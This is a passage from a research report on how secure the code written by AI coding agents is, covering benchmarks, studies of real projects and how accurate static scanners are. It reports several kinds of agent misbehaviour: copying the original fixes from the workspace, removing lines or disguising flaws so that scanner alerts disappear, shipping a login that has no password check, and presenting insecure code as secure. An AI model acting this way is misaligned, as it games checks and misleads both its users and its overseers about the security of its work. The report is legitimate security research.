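These rates apply to unusually difficult tasks, since human developers had made a security mistake on every one. SusVibes therefore measures how often agents make security mistakes on tasks where people already have, but not how common such tasks are.

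Endor Labs, another security company, has run newer agents on the SusVibes tasks throughout 2026. Its results for Anthropic's models in Claude Code come closest to a record of one agent over several generations. The first three rows come from Endor Labs' early table, the fourth from a later post and the last from its September results. The final column is the working and secure rate divided by the working rate.

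| Model in Claude Code | Tested | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2026 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 69.8% | 10.1% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 81.0% | 8.4% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 87.2% | 20.1% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

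Endor Labs changed its scoring in June, after Compagna (2026) found that some agents had copied the original fix from files left in the workspace or recalled it from training. The scores of the leading agents at the time changed little. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Cursor moved from 23.5% to 24.0% on the combined measure, and GPT-5.4 in Codex from 17.3% to 21.8%. Corrections of that size wouldn't explain the rise from 8.4% to 37.4%. Recall from training might explain part of the rise, because Endor Labs saw signs of recall in Fable 5.1's run, on tasks it uses as traps and excludes from the score.

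The measured vulnerability rate for Codex with GPT-5.4 also varied widely between tests. IOActive's detectors marked 17% of the programs Codex wrote as vulnerable. On the SusVibes tasks, about 65% of Codex's working solutions were insecure under the new scoring.

### Whether newer models write safer code

In July, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported that the average pass rate had hardly changed after four rounds of testing and more than 100 models. The October figures weaken this pessimistic case only slightly, given the problems with the averages.

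Comparing the best model in each round avoids some of those problems and shows almost no progress. Veracode (2025) reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in October 2025, and the leaders scored 73% a year later. Each task in a set of 80 is worth 1.25 points, so the difference is less than one task. Veracode said in its October 2026 release that the new score broke a previous high of 68%, but its *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) had already noted that July's leader scored 68%, below the 72% of the year before.

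Anthropic's models did improve over the same period, from 49% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 73% for Claude Opus 5.5. The difference, about 19 tasks in 80, is too large to attribute to chance. Developers who stayed with Anthropic's top models therefore saw a large gain, even though the highest score among all models barely changed.

In IOActive's ranking, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 57.2% and GPT-5.4, several generations later, scored 59.5%. StarCoder2, an older open model with 15 billion parameters, beat both with 62.8%. These results seem to support the pessimists, but IOActive's score doesn't measure whether the code works, so a model that leaves out part of a feature has fewer chances to introduce a flaw. This may partly explain why an older model can outscore a newer one.

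In tests that check both security and whether the code works, the claim that security has not improved held until early 2026. Endor Labs said at the time that function had improved dramatically and security had not. The first three rows of the table are consistent with that, but the last two are not. By September, the secure share of Claude Code's working solutions was about four times what it had been in March. On this evidence, the claim is out of date for agents, although more than half of the working solutions from the best agent in the table were still insecure.

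There is less to go on for live exploits. Neither BaxBench's headline figures nor Ong and Vikati's 12 sessions compare successive generations of models.

Security instructions don't solve the problem either. Veracode deliberately leaves them out, but the SusVibes agents had a general reminder to consider security in the results above. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger versions on SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. In the first, the agent picked the likely CWE types from a list before writing the code with those in mind. The share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share that worked fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. In the second, the researchers told the agent exactly which type of flaw to avoid, and still only 15.1% of solutions were both working and secure. The researchers suspect that agents preoccupied with security neglect other requirements.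 *BaxBench* reports a similar trade-off between security and correctness.

In IOActive's tests, the effect of security prompts depended on the provider. Anthropic's models gained 5.4 to 6.8 points and OpenAI's at most 1.2, while four of five locally run models got worse. On average, prompts that showed examples of secure and insecure code helped most. Adding an instruction to review and fix the output removed the average gain. Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or early 2026, and newer models may make better use of instructions.

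Letting agents test their own work has also had mixed results. IOActive scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 55.9% on its own and 63.4% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.4 rose from 59.5% on its own to 78.7% in Codex. Both applications also add their own instructions and tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from testing. Every SusVibes agent could run its code too, but most of their working solutions were still insecure. Running code helps an agent fix the problems that its tests reveal. If an agent doesn't consider timing attacks, it won't test for them, and the password function will pass its tests while still being vulnerable.

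### Comparisons with human programmers

These pass rates don't show whether people would do better. Veracode and Endor Labs compare AI systems with one another. SusVibes includes human work, but the researchers selected only tasks that developers had first got wrong and later fixed. A fair baseline would require programmers to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, without knowing that the test is about security.

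Morkonda and colleagues summarise three studies that involved people, all using earlier tools. The results conflict. Perry and colleagues found that developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than those without one. Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference in tasks involving low-level C programming. Asare and colleagues compared code written entirely by models with code written by people and found that the models did about as well, with small variations between types of flaw. None of these studies tested an agent that works through a whole repository by itself. So even with a reliable failure rate for agents, someone choosing between two packages could not tell whether the human-written one is safer.

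## Vulnerabilities observed in agent-written code in real projects

Field studies examine code that people have merged into a project or put online, so the researchers don't choose the tasks. Their results vary even more than those of controlled tests. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) found vulnerabilities in 91% of the applications it audited. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found suspicious patterns in 2.9% of agents' pull requests, compared with 4.6% of people's. The two studies looked at different kinds of software and counted different things, and neither can show whether agents write less secure code than people do.

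### Applications built by prompting

To find vibe-coded applications, Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for files and tags left by Claude Code and by Lovable, a platform that builds web applications from prompts, and found 74,800 repositories. After removing tutorials and very small projects, they kept an application only if an agent had signed its first commit (a saved set of changes), at least 90% of its commits and at least 90% of its lines. This left 9,041 applications. The median application had 8,254 lines of code and took about eight days to develop.

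Of these, 984 were web applications that anyone could visit. The researchers picked 200 at random and ran four automated audits on each, using Claude Code and GitHub Copilot with two sets of security instructions. The audits produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. Merging these and removing flaws that no agent had introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then checked whether a visitor's input could reach the flawed code and tried a harmless attack on the live site, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers examined each remaining case and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. Counting all 2,125 candidates as vulnerabilities would have overstated the total by 79%.

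The vulnerabilities, 66% of which were of high or critical severity, affected 182 of the 200 applications. One application, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed customers' information and let an attacker take full control of its server. Broken access control was the largest category, affecting 64% of the applications. It includes missing checks like the one in the tool library's loan pages.

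More than half of the vulnerabilities broke a security rule that the user's request did not state, such as checking permissions on the server. Another 50 came from work that an agent had postponed and never finished. In one application, a comment in the login code said to add password verification later and "for now, just log them in". The application went online without the password check, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user.

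The audit probably didn't miss much. Two outside researchers reviewed 20 of the repositories without seeing the reports and found nothing it had missed. With a sample that small, though, up to 15% of repositories could contain something they would have caught. The workflow also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a test application, though the models may have seen some of them in training.

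A more serious limitation is that Deng and colleagues had no comparison group of human-written sites. They print figures from OWASP, a non-profit that tracks web security, next to their own, but warn against comparing the two directly because the scope and detection methods are so different. For broken access control, OWASP's rate is 3.74% of applications and theirs is 64%. A fair comparison would apply the same four audits and validation to human-written sites of similar size and age.

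### Agents' pull requests in established projects

Vulnerability rates are much lower in projects where maintainers decide what to merge. Most of this evidence comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened under their own names: Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Its most widely used subset contains 33,596 pull requests to repositories with more than 100 stars.

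Kraishan searched the lines that pull requests added for text patterns associated with eight types of flaw. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, ran the static scanner Semgrep on security-related pull requests. Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, ran it on pull requests that maintainers had merged or closed without discussion.

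| Study | Agent pull requests | What it counted | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 7,708 in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript | At least one suspicious pattern in the added lines | 1,225 pull requests | 2.9% for agents, 4.6% for people |
| Rabbi and colleagues | 675 related to security, in several languages | At least one new Semgrep alert | None | 15.4% |
| Hasan and colleagues | 4,762 in Python, without discussion | Change in the total number of Semgrep alerts | None | No change in 98.5% |

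The 98.5% figure is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. A pull request that removes one alert and adds another leaves the total unchanged, so it counts as harmless even if the new flaw is worse. Among the undiscussed Cursor pull requests that maintainers accepted, 9.8% introduced a flaw that lets a program use unlimited resources, and 9.8% fixed one. Codex wrote 4,557 of the 4,762 pull requests, so the result may not apply to the other four agents. Many changes to a Python project, such as a new test or a clearer error message, are also unlikely to affect security.

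Rabbi and colleagues looked only at work on sensitive code and counted any new alert, even if the same pull request removed others. Both choices raise the rate. Their results suggest that review did little to filter out these alerts. In their combined figures for the five agents, 51 of the 354 merged pull requests (14%) introduced at least one alert, compared with 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%). But an alert isn't a confirmed vulnerability. More than a third of the 853 alerts concerned inefficient text-matching patterns, which an attacker can sometimes use to slow down a server, and nearly all of those were in rejected pull requests from Copilot.

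The number of security-related pull requests also depends on how "security-related" is defined. Rabbi and colleagues searched for keywords and had a Gemini model confirm the matches. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, checked keyword matches by hand and found 1,293 among the same 33,596 pull requests, nearly twice as many as Rabbi and colleagues. Most of these strengthened a project through tests, documentation, configuration or better error handling, and relatively few fixed a specific vulnerability. Maintainers took longer to review the security-related pull requests than the agents' other pull requests and merged them less often.

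### Five agents compared with people

Of the studies in the table, only Kraishan's has a human comparison group. The group consists of 4,027 pull requests that people made between December 2024 and July 2025 in 810 repositories where agents also worked. Kraishan limited how many could come from any one repository.

On this measure agents did slightly better than people, mainly because they left fewer passwords and keys in the code and used functions such as eval less often. The share of pull requests with at least one suspicious pattern was 1.6% for Cursor, 2.5% for Codex and 9.5% for Claude Code. Codex wrote 59% of the agent pull requests in this analysis, so the average for all agents depends heavily on Codex.

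The agent and human pull requests were also not all "in the same repositories." Only 9,750 of the agents' 33,596 pull requests came from the 810 repositories in the human sample. Kraishan's comparison of reverts (changes that maintainers later undo) includes 23,248 agent pull requests, so more than half came from other repositories.

Searching for text patterns is a crude way to find flaws. An early version of Kraishan's path traversal pattern matched ordinary import statements and inflated the count about 150-fold before he corrected it. None of the eight patterns can detect a missing permission check, which is among the most common problems in vibe-coded applications, so the tool library's loan pages would have passed.

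Reverts give a rough measure of quality that doesn't depend on a scanner. Kraishan found that 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests were reverted within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's, with no clear difference between people and the other three agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. It also found that bug fixes came right after agents' commits less often than chance would predict. These results count against the idea that agents' code breaks unusually often. They are weaker evidence about security, because developers have no reason to revert a change if nobody has noticed the vulnerability in it.

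### Tracing published vulnerabilities to a tool

Researchers can also start with known vulnerabilities and check whether AI coding tools introduced them. SSLab, a security lab at Georgia Tech, maintains *Vibe Security Radar*, a public list of vulnerabilities these tools introduced.

Suppose a member of the tool library reports the flaw in the loan pages and it receives a CVE number. The volunteer fixes it by replacing the line that fetches any loan by its number with one that also checks who is asking. According to its method page, the Vibe Security Radar would trace the flaw in this way:

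1. It collects the report from public vulnerability databases and finds the commit that fixed the flaw.
2. It runs git blame, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find where the faulty line came from.
3. It checks that earlier commit for signs of 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line, a bot's email address or a phrase in the commit message.
4. A language model studies the fix to understand the flaw, then judges whether the AI-written commit caused it or merely touched the same file.

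The agent's name is on the original commit, so the Radar would probably list the flaw. If the volunteer had deleted the name, the search would have ended at the third step. Git blame also provides less information when a fix only adds a missing check, because the fix replaces no faulty line.

The dashboard lists 78 AI-linked CVEs for May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them high or critical. The lab had scanned 46,831 vulnerability reports, but only 24% came with a fix, so it could trace about 11,200 at most. *Bad Vibes*, an April 2026 announcement from Georgia Tech, reports an earlier count of 74, with 18 cases in 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026, including 35 in March.

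The true number is probably much higher. Hanqing Zhao, the Radar's founder, estimated in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that there were five to ten times as many cases as the Radar detects, or roughly 400 to 700. His example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with over 300 security advisories. He said OpenClaw relied heavily on vibe coding, but its developers had removed most traces of AI, so the lab could confirm only about 20 cases. He extrapolated from projects like this one, and nobody has checked his estimate against a sample of code whose authorship is known.

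The Georgia Tech SSLab calls its numbers "a strict lower bound" in the project's README, which is a little too strong. The lab also says there that its initial screening has a precision of about 80% and that results may contain errors. Further checks should remove many of the false matches, but any that remain would inflate the count. It would also be wrong to conclude that AI causes 0.17% of vulnerabilities (74 out of the 43,849 reports scanned at that point), because the remaining reports include code whose authorship the lab couldn't determine, as Hanqing Zhao explained in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*.

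Tools that sign their work also look worse in the Radar's results. Claude Code appears most often, but Hanqing Zhao says it always leaves a signature, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. Suppose two tools each cause 100 published vulnerabilities. If one signs 90% of its commits and the other signs 10%, the Radar could link about 90 cases to the first and 10 to the second. A company could therefore make its tool look better by removing the signature.

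The same bias affects the credit tools get for repairs. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found traces of coding agents on commits linked to fixes for 469 security advisories, and Claude was again the most visible. Anyone using the Radar to judge agents' overall effect on software security would also need to count those repairs.

### Who uses agents, and for what

Even with perfect labels, agents' code and people's code might differ for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. The difficulty of the work, for example, could confound the comparison by affecting both the choice of author and the number of flaws.

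Differences in the tasks that agents and humans do are probably the hardest problem to remove when comparing the security of their code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites a finding that 23% of agents' commits change test files, compared with 13% of human commits. Attackers can rarely reach test code, so an author who writes more of it will seem to write more secure code. Kraishan also suggests that people may give agents small, well-defined jobs.

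An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 10% of changes to code that handles visitors' input contain a flaw, as do 1% of all other changes, regardless of who writes them. If 40% of people's changes and 21% of agents' changes involve visitors' input, the overall rates are 4.6% for people and 2.9% for agents. Kraishan found these same rates, which could therefore arise even if agents were no better than people at either kind of change.

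The people and projects involved also differ. Many AIDev repositories have experienced maintainers, while someone who has never programmed can publish a vibe-coded application within days. Existing code may also affect the security of what an agent writes. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) studies how agents copy insecure patterns already in a repository. An agent used mostly in poorly secured projects could therefore write less secure code than an equally capable agent used elsewhere.

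Review affects which code gets counted. A maintainer can reject a risky pull request, but many vibe-coded applications go online without anyone checking them. Kraishan could not test whether reviewers read agents' work more closely than people's, because the dataset has review records only for agents. Human comparison groups may also include unlabelled AI-written code, which would make any real difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

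Matching can remove some of these differences. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) compared 36,467 human-written files with 19,816 files whose comments credited an AI tool. It matched each AI file with two human files from the same repository, in the same language and of similar length where possible. This deals with differences between projects, but matched files may still do different things, such as handling passwords and formatting dates. Most of the AI files also came from general chat models such as ChatGPT, so the results apply more to code that people pasted in than to code written by agents. Randomly assigning real tasks to agents and people would solve the problem of differing tasks, but none of these studies did that.

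### Flaws per line and flaws in total

Agents can write a lot of code quickly, so it matters whether a study counts flaws per line or in total. Deng and colleagues report both for vibe-coded applications:

| Lines of code | Applications | Flaws per application | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
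| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |

The largest applications had about a quarter as many flaws per line as the smallest, but nearly six times as many per application. Some of the fall in density may be because auditors missed a larger share of the flaws in the bigger codebases.

Flaws per line is the better measure for comparing authors who write different amounts. The total number of flaws matters more to someone deciding whether to install an application, because an attacker may need only one. The rate and the total can move in opposite directions. If adopting agents cuts a team's flaws from 0.8 to 0.4 per 1,000 lines but raises its yearly output from 10,000 lines to 30,000, the team adds 12 new flaws a year instead of 8.

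The size of Claude Code's pull requests probably explains much of its poor result in Kraishan's study. They were about twice as likely as people's to contain a suspicious pattern, but the median one changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Per line, the difference was negligible. The Radar's count is also a total, so it could rise as agents write more code, even if each line were getting safer. According to Hanqing Zhao, Claude Code alone made more than 4% of public commits on GitHub in one month of early 2026, and its share was still growing.

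### How field results compare with laboratory rates

The 2.9% rate for agents' pull requests is far below the 45% failure rate in Veracode's first round of tests, partly because Veracode chose tasks that tend to lead to flaws, and most pull requests don't involve that kind of code. The 15.4% rate for security-related pull requests falls between the two, as one would expect if that work is riskier than average but less risky than Veracode's tasks. Detection and review also differed, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap each factor explains.

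The 91% rate for whole applications fits the laboratory results better, because even a modest failure rate per function adds up across an application. The causes are similar too. In the SusVibes tests, agents often wrote features that worked but were insecure, and most of the vulnerabilities in vibe-coded applications involved rules that don't affect whether a feature appears to work.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether an agent would reintroduce 70 of the vulnerabilities they had studied in real projects. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent to build the same feature again. With a short prompt and GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range model, the flaw returned in 25.7% of runs. This doesn't prove that the newer model is safer than the original ones, because the researchers selected cases where an agent had already failed. Agents' results vary from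 run to run, so the original models might also have avoided some of these flaws on a second attempt.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Asking for code that was "ready for production" cut the flaw's recurrence rate to 11.0%, while a detailed technical prompt raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less judgment. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, did no better than Terra. The production prompt helped much more than security instructions did in SusVibes, but SusVibes also required the feature to work, while this experiment counted only whether the flaw came back. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw came back, the agent had recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix.

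Claude Code had the highest rate of suspicious patterns among the five agents in Kraishan's data from real projects, but an Anthropic model tied for first in Veracode's October 2026 laboratory tests. The difference is partly due to the size and age of Claude Code's pull requests. Kraishan's data ends in July 2025, so it can't show whether the improvement Endor Labs measured during 2026 has reached real projects.

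## How well scanners separate secure from insecure AI-written code

The clean-scan formula uses the share of AI-written code that is vulnerable, the scanner's recall, and its false-alarm rate. Measuring the last two requires comparing the scanner's alerts with ground truth, which few studies have done. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) reviewed nine studies of secure code generation published in leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used scanners to evaluate the code. Some also had people check it, but those studies rarely explained where the people and the scanners disagreed.

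### From matching patterns to tracing data

Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL are all widely used scanners, but they differ in how much of a program they consider at once.

Bandit turns a Python program into a syntax tree, a structured record of what each line does, and runs small checks over it. One check reports calls to eval. Semgrep's rules follow the syntax of the source code, so a developer can write one by copying a risky line and replacing its details with placeholders. Both tools are fast because they mostly examine one place in the code at a time.

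That is often too narrow for a flaw like the SQL injection in the tool library's search box. The visitor's text might arrive in one function, pass through another that trims the spaces, and reach the database in a third. CodeQL loads the whole program into a database and runs queries on it. A query for SQL injection lists sources, where outside text enters the program, and sinks, such as the function that runs database commands. It then looks for a path from a source to a sink with no step known to make the text safe. This method, called taint analysis, depends on the lists. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* cites work on FlowDroid, an established taint analyser for Android apps, which raised false alarms and missed real flaws because its fixed lists ignored each app's purpose.

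All three miss the flaw in the loan pages. A taint query would trace the loan number from the visitor to the database, but it would correctly report nothing, because the application passes the number as a separate value instead of pasting it into the command, which makes injection impossible. The vulnerability is a missing check that the visitor is the borrower. To detect it, a scanner would need a rule that only the borrower may fetch a loan, and the people who write general-purpose rules know nothing about the tool library. The volunteer could add such a rule herself, but if she had thought of it, she would probably have asked for the check. Logic errors are hard to detect for the same reason. For example, a login function can let everyone in without containing any suspicious calls.

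### Recall and precision on three benchmarks

The fullest measurements come from *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, a November 2026 study by Lunghi, Djire and colleagues. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on Python programs written by three AI models, then compared the scanners' alerts with a separate judgment of whether each program was secure. They left out CodeQL because they needed scanners fast enough to run after every line.

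The researchers chose three benchmarks that suit scanners to different degrees. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks aimed at MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses, with separate tests for whether the program works and whether it is secure. Many of these weaknesses leave no pattern for a scanner to match. The researchers also used the 84 Python tasks that need only one file from BaxBench, which tests security by attacking running web backends. RiskyPy, with 73 tasks, is the most favorable to scanners because it includes a task only if Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a capable model's solution to it.

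The researchers used GPT-5.1 to judge which RiskyPy programs were insecure, because using the same scanners would have been circular. To check its judgments, two software engineering experts labelled the same 50 programs. They agreed on 33, with one expert considering 30 programs secure and the other 17. GPT-5.1 agreed with each expert on about three quarters of the programs, and with both on 28 of the 33 where they agreed with each other. RiskyPy's labels are therefore weaker evidence than a working exploit, though GPT-5.1 agreed with each expert more often than the experts agreed with each other.

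The table covers only programs that worked. The last column follows from the other figures.

| Benchmark | Model | Working programs | Insecure | Recall | Precision | Insecure after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.6% | 83.3% | 88% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.3% | 80.0% | 81% |
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% | 61% |
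| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 12 | 66.7% | 87.5% | 70.0% | 50% (1 of 2) |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 41.5% | 68.0% | 57% |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% | 42% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 46% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 81.0% | 61.2% | 48% |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% | 27% |

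On SecEvalPlus, the scanners performed much like the hypothetical weak scanner with 5% recall. Nearly every program got a clean scan, so the share of insecure programs was almost the same among those that passed as in the whole sample. Fixing every flaw the scanners reported would have left more than 94% of the insecure programs insecure. Precision was 75% to 83%, but for the two Qwen models this was close to the base rate, so a flagged program was about as likely to be insecure as one picked at random.

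### What a clean scan was worth

The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models, show how much the value of a clean scan can vary. On BaxBench, 68 of its 166 working programs were insecure. The scanners flagged 22 of those 68, along with 35 of the 98 secure programs, so recall was 32.4% and the false-alarm rate was 35.7%. The formula gives

P(insecure | clean scan) = 0.410 × 0.676 / (0.410 × 0.676 + 0.590 × 0.643) = 0.42

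Attackers could exploit 46 of the 109 programs with a clean scan (42%), compared with 41% of all working programs. Choosing only programs with clean scans would therefore have been no safer than ignoring the scans.

On RiskyPy, 96 of 211 working programs were insecure. The scanners flagged 90 of those 96, but they also flagged 99 of the 115 secure programs, a false-alarm rate of 86.1%:

P(insecure | clean scan) = 0.455 × 0.063 / (0.455 × 0.063 + 0.545 × 0.139) = 0.27

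Here a clean scan did lower the risk, from 45.5% to 27%, but an alert raised it only to 47.6%.

The difference comes from what triggered the alerts. BaxBench requires each server to accept connections from other machines so that the exploits can reach it, and one Semgrep rule flags the line that allows this. Secure and insecure programs both need that line, so the most common alert was unrelated to whether an attack would succeed. On RiskyPy, the obvious solution to each task uses a construction that the scanners flag. Almost every program got an alert, and the few that didn't had avoided the obvious solution and often its flaw.

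The improvement on RiskyPy is based on only 22 programs, 6 of them insecure, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 48%. The programs also aren't fully independent, because they come from three runs of the same tasks. But the risk also fell by about 10 points for each of the other two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

A package page doesn't show which of these situations applies. A clean scan is better evidence when the program does something that the scanner usually reports, such as parsing XML files or running system commands. Most of the code in most packages does nothing like this, so we would expect no alerts whether or not those packages are secure.

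### When the model repairs what the scanner reports

Agents usually see the alerts before any user does. Lunghi and colleagues tested several ways of passing these alerts to a model. In their main method, Steering, Semgrep checks the program after each new line. If it raises an alert, the testing software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and some advice to the prompt, and has the model continue from there. A variant called Comment puts the warning in the code instead. An older method, FDSP, starts once the program is finished. The model proposes several repairs, and the process repeats until no alerts remain or the attempts run out. They ran FDSP once with Bandit and once with Semgrep.

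Testing four methods with three models gave 12 comparisons on RiskyPy. The share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. The share that worked and were secure according to the independent judge rose significantly in only 2 and fell in 7, though none of the falls was statistically significant. The two changes differed most when DeepSeek used FDSP with Semgrep. Working programs without alerts rose from 10.0% to 58.4% of the total, while working and secure programs rose from 52.5% to 61.6%, which was not a statistically significant increase.

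Much of the apparent improvement probably came from false alarms. Between 39% and 52% of the working programs that the scanner flagged were already secure, so rewriting them removed alerts without removing any vulnerability. In other cases the model broke the program. In 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases where an alert had interrupted Steering on RiskyPy, the alert disappeared and the program still worked but remained insecure. The model may have disguised the flaw in some of these programs, and others may have had a second flaw that the scanner never reported.

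In 79 of 83 cases on BaxBench, the models removed the line that makes the server reachable, even though the prompt told them to ignore any advice that conflicted with the task. Under Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and resisted attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. The share that the exploits could break into also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but an exploit can't break into a server it can't reach. An agent that tests its own work might not notice the problem, since the changed server still answers on the developer's machine and fails only once it goes online.

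These experiments support the Goodhart prediction that alerts will fall faster than exploitable flaws when models repair code against a scanner. A study that uses the same scanner to guide a model and to grade it will therefore overstate the improvement. The models worked on single files without a coding agent's tools, so the size of the effect may differ for Claude Code or Codex.

### Checks by people and by exploit

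Firouzi and Ghafari had people check 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks, each targeting one type of weakness. GPT-4o had already criticised and revised its first drafts. One reviewer examined every program for the weakness its task targeted, and another independently examined 108 of them, with very close agreement. Firouzi and Ghafari found that 39% of the 1,080 programs were vulnerable.

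Semgrep flagged 40% of the programs as vulnerable, almost exactly the true share, but it often flagged secure programs and missed vulnerable ones. CodeQL flagged only 20%. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published figures.

| Scanner | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | Vulnerable after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | 11% | 32% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | 32% | 30% |

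Semgrep and CodeQL both did better here than Bandit and Semgrep did on BaxBench, and a clean scan from either lowered the risk that the code was insecure from 39% to about 30%. The paper reports that 65% of Semgrep's results and 61% of CodeQL's matched the reviewers' labels. But its recall and precision figures imply about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, which would make CodeQL more accurate.

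Together, the two scanners flagged 58% of the vulnerable programs, only 4 percentage points more than Semgrep alone. Semgrep flagged 54% and the other scanner flagged 34%, but both flagged the same 30%. A program that passed both scanners still had about a 30% chance of being vulnerable. The true risk may be higher, because the reviewers looked for only one type of weakness in each program.

One flaw that both scanners missed was in code that redirects visitors to another page. The code was supposed to allow only addresses at example.com, and it checked for that domain at the start of the address. An address like https://example.com@evil.com may pass this check, but a browser treats everything before the @ as a username and goes to evil.com. GPT-4o kept presenting the code as secure and corrected it only after the researchers mentioned the kind of attack.

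Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, tested whether code with a clean scan could still be exploited. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three security datasets, and 654 files produced no alerts. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, analyzed those files and flagged 394 possible vulnerabilities in 235 of them. The same model then wrote exploits and ran them in isolated containers. It confirmed at least one vulnerability in 83 files, or 12.7% of those with a clean scan.

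This is good evidence that clean code can be exploitable, but 12.7% is a poor estimate of how often. Of the 120 confirmed vulnerabilities, 106 came from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky code. In SecurityEval, which has more ordinary programming tasks, the model confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected flaws. Because the same model proposed and confirmed the flaws, it may also have repeated its mistakes. It confirmed every suspected case of two kinds of weak random number generation, perhaps because it relied on the same surface clues in both steps. The study may also have missed vulnerabilities, since nobody attacked the 419 clean files in which the model had proposed no flaws, and some exploits may have failed because the containers had no network access. The study has no exploit results for the flagged files, so it can't show whether a clean scan lowered the risk.

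Its list of missed flaws is more useful than its rate. The model confirmed six cases of missing authorization (CWE-862), which is also the weakness in the tool library's loan pages. Neither scanner had reported that type of flaw in any of the 1,355 files.

### Different scanners, different answers

Whether a program gets a clean scan also depends on the choice of scanner. In Lunghi and colleagues' BaxBench results, Semgrep flagged 34.1% of DeepSeek's original programs, Bandit flagged 0.8%, and exploits succeeded against 32.1%. A developer who ran only Bandit could have put a "no alerts" badge on more than 99% of the programs. Semgrep passed fewer programs, but its alerts didn't identify the exploitable ones either, so it was no better a guide.

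Older results show similar disagreement in other languages. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) ran three scanners on C and C++ code from ten models, including GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5. CodeQL reported 37 types of weakness, Snyk Code 10 and Meta's CodeShield 3. When the researchers asked the models for secure code, CodeQL's count fell to 29 but Snyk Code's rose to 12. Without ground truth, the study can't establish whether the request helped. CodeQL also skipped files that didn't compile, so a report with no alerts could mean that it had never analysed some of the code.

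### What scanners do well

Scanning is still fast enough to be useful to developers. Pourleyli and colleagues' two scanners checked all 1,355 files in 77 seconds. Having a model read the clean files and attack the suspicious ones took almost 29 hours and 96 million tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies charge for. A developer can run a scanner after every change, which may be worth the time even if recall is low.

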